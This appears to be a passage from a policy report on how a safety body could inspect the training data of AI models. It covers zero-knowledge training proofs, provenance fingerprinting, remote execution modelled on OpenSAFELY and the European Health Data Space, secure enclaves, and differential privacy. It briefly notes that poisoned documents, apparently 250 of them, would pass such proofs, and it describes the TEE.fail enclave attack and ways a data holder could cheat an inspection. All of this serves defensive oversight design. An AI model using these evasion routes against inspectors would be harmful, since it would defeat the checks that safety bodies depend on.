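Akgül and colleagues report a faster system, which takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step and less than 200 milliseconds to check the final proof. They do not name the model they fine-tuned, so readers cannot tell whether the speed comes from the method or from a smaller model. The simplified arithmetic required by the proofs made the model slightly worse at predicting text. The system can enforce limits on the training data, such as a maximum of 5 per cent medical items, without revealing which items the developer used. These limits rely on the labels in the commitment, so a medical record labelled "general" would not count towards the medical limit.

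| Method | Largest model tested | Added cost | What the safety body relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of training data (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters; 124 million for simulated cheating | 1.3 per cent of training, plus re-runs | Access to the data, weights and code |
| Training witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Up to 19 per cent more time and 11 per cent more memory | A program on the developer's machines that the developer cannot forge |
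| Zero-knowledge proof of LoRA (Liao and colleagues) | 13 billion, with most weights unchanged | About 1,000 times the cost of each step | The cryptography and a correct description of the training step |

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that even with a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier has to know the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. A joint laboratory could probably accept this disclosure more easily than a company could.

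Inspectors can also use such proofs to learn about the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to a dataset and the model's weights and proves that training on the data produced the model. An auditor can then request a calculation over the committed data and receive the result with a proof that it is correct. For example, the auditor could find out how many documents mention a certain toxin without reading any of them.

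These systems cannot yet handle full pretraining. *OVIG* (2026) describes current proofs as costly and difficult to use for routine training of large models. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) state in their paper's title that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible, but Liu and Sharma describe the paper as a formal sketch that needs dedicated hardware.

All three methods in the table need the developer's cooperation. If a developer refuses, an outsider can only look for traces of a dataset in the model's answers. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the vocabulary and meaning of those answers with a sample of the suspected data. In tests on medical and legal data, the method still worked after the trainer had paraphrased the data or passed its knowledge through a second model. It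 can support a hospital's claim that a developer trained on its records, but the hospital needs a sample of those records for the comparison. It cannot produce a complete list of the data the developer used.

### What a proof leaves open

Even a perfect proof shows only that a model was trained on a particular dataset. If the declared dataset contains the 250 poisoned documents, the proof will correctly confirm that the model was trained on them. The proof would also be valid if the dataset were a stolen archive, or a collection of chemical weapons recipes labelled "general science". The safety body must also check that the model offered to users has the same weights as the one in the proof.

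These methods therefore answer one of the five inspection questions: whether the declared data is the data the developer used to train the model. They can help to establish what the data contains when an inspector knows exactly what to search for or count. They stop a developer from later changing its account of where the data came from and whether it had permission to use it, but do not show that the account was true. They also do not show how the data affects the model, although inspectors who train a small model to test this can be sure they are using the right data.

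The published experiments are also much smaller than frontier training runs. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, about 200 times as many as the largest model Liu and Sharma tested. Meta trained it on about 1,700 times as much text as Choi and colleagues used for GPT-2. The experiments do not show how well the methods would work across thousands of processors, some of which fail and restart during training. They also do not cover reinforcement learning or a determined attack by a state on the recording program.

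A joint laboratory could get some benefit sooner from small post-training datasets, such as the 2,000 technical reports that foreigners may not read. The two inspectors from the supplying state would calculate the root of a hash tree from the exact texts they had graded. The laboratory would then fine-tune its model and give a zero-knowledge proof tied to the same root. The inspectors' foreign colleagues could compare the roots without seeing the reports. They would still depend on the two inspectors' grades, but the state could not show the inspectors one set of reports and have the laboratory train on another.

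The inspectors would have to grade the reports after the laboratory had cleaned and divided them for training, because any later change would produce a different root. The laboratory would also have to use LoRA or a similar method, since proving an update to all the weights of a large model still takes too much computation.

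## Running an inspector's checks where the data is held

Foreign inspectors who are not allowed to read the restricted technical reports could still write a program to process them. In this arrangement, called remote execution, the data stays where its holder keeps it, the inspector sends a program to run on it, and only approved results leave. The inspector can learn things that are missing from a provenance record, and the holder discloses much less than it would by handing over a copy of the data. Medical researchers already work this way on a large scale, and a few organisations have tried a version of it on AI models.

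### Health records in England

OpenSAFELY is a system for analysing the records of general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) in England. It covers more than 58 million patients, according to the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford, which helped to develop it during the COVID-19 pandemic. The records stay in the data centres of the companies that supply GPs' software. OpenSAFELY and the Bennett Institute (2025) describe how an analysis works:

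1. The researcher reads a public description of the tables and columns, which contains no patient's data.
2. OpenSAFELY generates random dummy records with the same layout. The researcher writes a program and tests it on these.
3. NHS England, which is legally responsible for the service, must approve the project before the program can run on real records.
4. The system runs the program automatically inside the data holder's own secure environment.
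5. A permanent public log shows who submitted the program and when.
6. The researcher views summary tables and graphs in a secure viewer. At least two trained people check any results that the researcher wants to take out.

OpenSAFELY's output checkers have to pass an exam and, like the analysts, cannot see the raw data. They clear most requests in under seven days, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025). By spring 2026, analysts at 30 organisations had used the system for more than 200 projects (OpenSAFELY, 2026). Until February 2026, they could use it only for questions about COVID-19. NHS England now charges £25,000 per project, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026).

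OpenSAFELY is good evidence that outsiders can do complicated analysis without reading the records, but a safety body could not copy all of its rules. OpenSAFELY requires researchers to publish their code, which lets other scientists check it. An inspector who published a search for a planted phrase would warn whoever planted it, so the safety body should show its program only to the approver until the inspection is over. Dummy records also lack the oddities of real ones, so a program that looks for hidden text may work on them and then fail on a scanned letter.

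### Genomes and the European Health Data Space

The European Genome-phenome Archive launched a federated network in 2022 for countries that forbid sending personal human data abroad, according to *Informe Final de un Nodo EGA* (2025), a report from the Spanish medical research programme IMPaCT. In the Federated European Genome-phenome Archive (FEGA), each country runs a node that stores genomes under that country's law and sends only public descriptions to a central catalogue. A researcher anywhere can find a dataset, but has to get access under the law of the country that holds it.

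The federated network of the European Genome–Phenome Archive (EGA) gained its first datasets in February 2024, from Poland, Norway and Sweden (EGA, 2024). *The Federated European Genome–Phenome Archive as a global network* (*Nature Genetics*, 2025) reports seven national nodes in 2024. EGA lists Canada as joining in 2024 and Switzerland in 2025.

The Federated European Genome-phenome Archive (FEGA) shows that states will publish descriptions of data that they refuse to export. It provides much less evidence about remote execution, because the network is still exploring analysis across its nodes, according to EMBL's *A federated future to support genomic medicine*. A safety body that received only such descriptions would be relying on provenance records.

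The European Health Data Space, an EU law in force since March 2025, goes further by requiring hospitals and other holders to make health data available for research and certain public tasks. A national "health data access body" issues permits, and permit holders must work in a closed computer system called a secure processing environment. Under Article 73, in the text on EUR-Lex, only people named in the permit may enter. The access body keeps access logs for at least a year, arranges regular audits and checks every download so that no personal data leaves. An applicant who needs only statistics can ask the access body to calculate them, and never sees the data. This can take about six months, so it suits planned checks better than urgent ones.

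In *D7.4 Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies*, their non-binding advice on how to build these environments, Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues (2026) expect that most users will be able to read the data on their screens, unlike in OpenSAFELY. They warn that no technical measure can reliably stop people from writing down what they see, and that cumbersome rules make people more tempted to do so. They treat running one program across several environments as optional.

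The law only partly suits an AI safety body. It allows data to be used for testing AI systems, but only as part of research related to health or care. Inspectors checking a medical assistant could probably get a permit, while those checking a general chatbot would have to explain the connection to health. An international organisation can join the cross-border network if it offers EU users equivalent access to its own data and meets the GDPR's conditions for transfers.

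Much of this system does not exist yet. The provisions on requirements for secure environments begin to apply on 26 March 2027, according to Kennedys' *The European Health Data Space is in force*. The European Commission published draft rules for the cross-border network only on 1 September 2026 (Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026)).

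### Trials inside protected hardware

In all these systems the data holder or an approver can read the inspector's program, but a safety body may need to hide parts of it, such as test questions or the phrases it suspects. Protected hardware, also called a secure enclave, can keep both sides' material secret. The processor encrypts everything in its memory, so even the company operating the machine cannot read it. The chip derives a key from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it, and uses the key to sign a hash of the software it is running. Each side compares that hash with the hash of the software it approved, and sends its secret material only if the two match.

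The non-profit OpenMined makes PySyft, free software that manages these approvals. It developed PySyft partly through pilots and partnerships with companies including Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and Reddit. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. GPT-2, an old public model, replaced Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's secret tests. A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of the model and the dataset, and each organisation approved the code before it ran.

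The whole process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run, which would presumably take longer with a larger dataset or a more suspicious partner.

Google announced the first trials with real secrets in August 2026 (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

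*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the arrangement worked but had several weaknesses. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and AVERI accepted that nobody outside Google could inspect it. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what software was running, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than the design intends. The AVERI test used a single graphics processor, and the largest models would need many linked together.

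Both trials tested a model, not its training data. The same design could be used with a training corpus in place of the weights and a safety body's test questions in place of the prompts. The program would report how many of the questions it found in the corpus, without showing the questions to the developer or the corpus to the inspectors.

### How answers leak

Results can expose someone even when they contain no individual record. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* gives an example in which one table shows that 8 of the 20 patients aged 21 to 30 have heart disease, and a second shows that 7 of the 19 men in that group do. Subtracting the second table from the first leaves a single woman, who has heart disease. Anyone who can identify her learns her diagnosis.

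OpenSAFELY therefore makes researchers remove any count of 7 or fewer and round the rest to the nearest 5. In the example, the men's count of 7 is removed and both groups become 20. The previous limit of 5 was too low, because a published 5 could only be a rounded 6 or 7. According to OpenSAFELY's *Updated output checking processes*, rounding has little effect on most findings because the system covers so many patients.

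Small counts matter much more to a safety body. If someone planted six records in a dataset, the rule would hide that count just as it hides a count of six patients. However, researchers may generally publish zeros, so an inspector who sees that a figure was removed still knows the count was between 1 and 7, which may be enough to justify a closer look.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal whether a particular person is in a database if someone asks enough questions. *Privacy Risks from Genomic Data-Sharing Beacons* (Shringarpure and Bustamante, 2015) examines databases that answered only questions such as "Does any genome here have an A at this position?" An attacker who already has a person's genome can ask about thousands of that person's variants. If the person is in the database, the answer is yes every time, apart from errors. If not, the answer will be no for some of the rarer variants.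 In simulations, 5,000 questions were enough to detect a member of a database of 1,000 people.

As a simplified example, suppose that each variant carried by someone who is not in the database has a 90 per cent chance of being there anyway, and that the variants are independent. The chance of 100 yeses in a row is then 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so an attacker who gets 100 yeses has strong evidence that the person is in the database. If everyone in the database has the same disease, the attacker has also learned a diagnosis. Checking each answer separately would not prevent this, so the checker has to consider all the questions together.

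### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits this kind of leak by adding random noise to answers. It has a precise definition. Take any two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A program M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Pr means probability, and ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's record can affect the result. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so adding someone's record can make any result at most 65 per cent more likely. An attacker who sees the result therefore learns little about whether that person is in the data. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise.

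For a simple count, the program can add noise drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. About 95 per cent of the time, the noise changes the count by at most 3/ε.

| ε | Usual range if the true count is 40 | Usual range if the true count is 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 to 43 | 3,997 to 4,003 |
| 0.5 | 34 to 46 | 3,994 to 4,006 |
| 0.1 | 10 to 70 | 3,970 to 4,030 |

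The noise hardly affects large counts but can make small ones useless. Inspectors can also ask only a limited number of questions, because the ε values of separate answers add up. If a health service allows a total ε of 1 and the inspectors divide it equally among 20 questions, each answer gets an ε of 0.05 and the noise can reach 60 in either direction. They would do better to ask two or three carefully planned questions.

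With an ε of 0.5 for one question, 250 planted records would still stand out clearly, but a single one would not. This is intended, because the method cannot hide one patient without also hiding one planted record. If each patient has several records, the program must add correspondingly more noise to protect each patient.

### Objections and replies

A data holder can refuse to run the program. According to OpenSAFELY (2026), more than 80 per cent of GP practices had agreed to activate its wider service by January 2026, but some had not. Medical researchers can often manage without a few practices, but an inspector can't assume that the missing data resembles the rest, because holders with something to hide are the most likely to refuse.

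Under the European Health Data Space, an access body, rather than the hospital, decides on applications to use health data and must give reasons if it refuses. A joint laboratory could likewise give the decision to someone other than the data's originator, and have its members approve a set of standard inspection programs before any data arrives. An approver may still have a good reason to reject a program, for example if its output could include whole sentences from patients' files. The inspectors can then rewrite the program. If a state rejects every version, the laboratory should leave the data out of training.

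A dishonest holder might accept the program but run it on a cleaned copy of the data. The program can detect this by calculating the dataset's hash and comparing it with the commitment from the training run. The comparison is worth little if the holder also controls the machine, because the holder could then fake the hash along with every other result.

Protected hardware makes this much harder, unless the chip's manufacturer and the machine's operator collude. But a state that owns the building has more ways to cheat than an ordinary cloud company. In 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server extracts secret keys from protected hardware using equipment that costs less than $1,000. An attacker with those keys could make false software look genuine. A neutral data centre that both sides guard is safer. If the data may not leave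 the state's territory, inspectors should at least watch the machine throughout the run. The operator can still switch the machine off, so the safety body should count an unexplained shutdown as a failed check.

The objection about browsing is harder to answer. The Bennett Institute sees an advantage in having researchers write their programs on dummy data, because this encourages them to plan their questions and not keep changing an analysis halfway through. But inspectors often need to change their questions as they go, because a strange page they notice by accident may lead them to a question they would never have thought to ask.

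The best available reply is to use the approach suggested for the web crawl, in which software flags unusual items and someone permitted to read the data opens those and a small random sample. The software can return only item numbers, so the inspectors who wrote it need not see any text. This approach would still miss oddities that the inspectors did not think of, unless the random sample happened to include them.

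### Applying the method to the hospital records

The test described earlier, which checks whether the model can repeat patients' details, needs the model and the records in the same place. That is easy while the laboratory still has its copy of the records. If the laboratory deleted that copy after training, it has the model and the health service has the records, and each may be unwilling to share what it has with the other.

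An enclave could bring them together, as one did with Google's weights and AVERI's prompts. The health service would first publish the layout of its records and some dummy patient records, so that the inspectors could write and test the program. The health service, the laboratory and any authority whose approval the law requires would then approve it.

The health service would also need to supply the records as they were when the laboratory used them, but doctors may have corrected some since. If the laboratory obtained them under a European Health Data Space permit, it could have asked the access body to store the formula for creating the dataset, which the law allows the body to keep even after the data is deleted. The program could then check the rebuilt dataset against the laboratory's commitment and report how many records had changed.

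If the test found 40 matches, as in the earlier example, OpenSAFELY's rules would allow the total to be released, but a breakdown by hospital might contain only blanks. A result of "between 1 and 7" would be enough to show that the model needs attention, since leaking even one patient's details is a problem.

A named inspector would still have to read the matches inside the secure environment, subject to the GDPR conditions described earlier. The European Health Data Space also forbids users from trying to re-identify patients. The inspector can therefore judge whether the text is specific enough to point to one person, but must not search online to find out who that person is.

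### Applying the method to the restricted reports

The foreign inspectors could send a program that grades each of the 2,000 technical reports on the same 0-to-2 hazard scale that the supplying state's two inspectors use. The foreign inspectors could develop the program on reports from their own countries, and the supplying state could read the code before agreeing to run it.

The state's main worry would be that the program's answer might contain hidden technical details. It can firmly limit how much gets out by restricting the size of the answer. If the program releases only the total for each grade, the answer is one of about two million possibilities and can carry about 21 bits of information, less than three letters of ordinary computer text. The state has good reason to release only these totals, because a separate grade for every report could carry almost 400 bytes, enough for a short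 paragraph.

Differential privacy would not help much here, because it hides whether a particular report is in the set, while the state wants to hide what its whole research programme is about.

The foreign inspectors could compare the program's totals with their colleagues' grades. If the two readers found five reports with dangerous steps and the program found 40, the safety body should ask for a second reader or leave the reports out. Close agreement would be reassuring only if the program grades accurately and the state ran it honestly. The foreign inspectors could test both by adding a few reports whose grades they already know. The state knows its own reports and would recognise the added ones if it saw them, so the inspectors should add them inside an enclave.

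The small-model trial described earlier could run in the same way, to measure what the reports do to a model.
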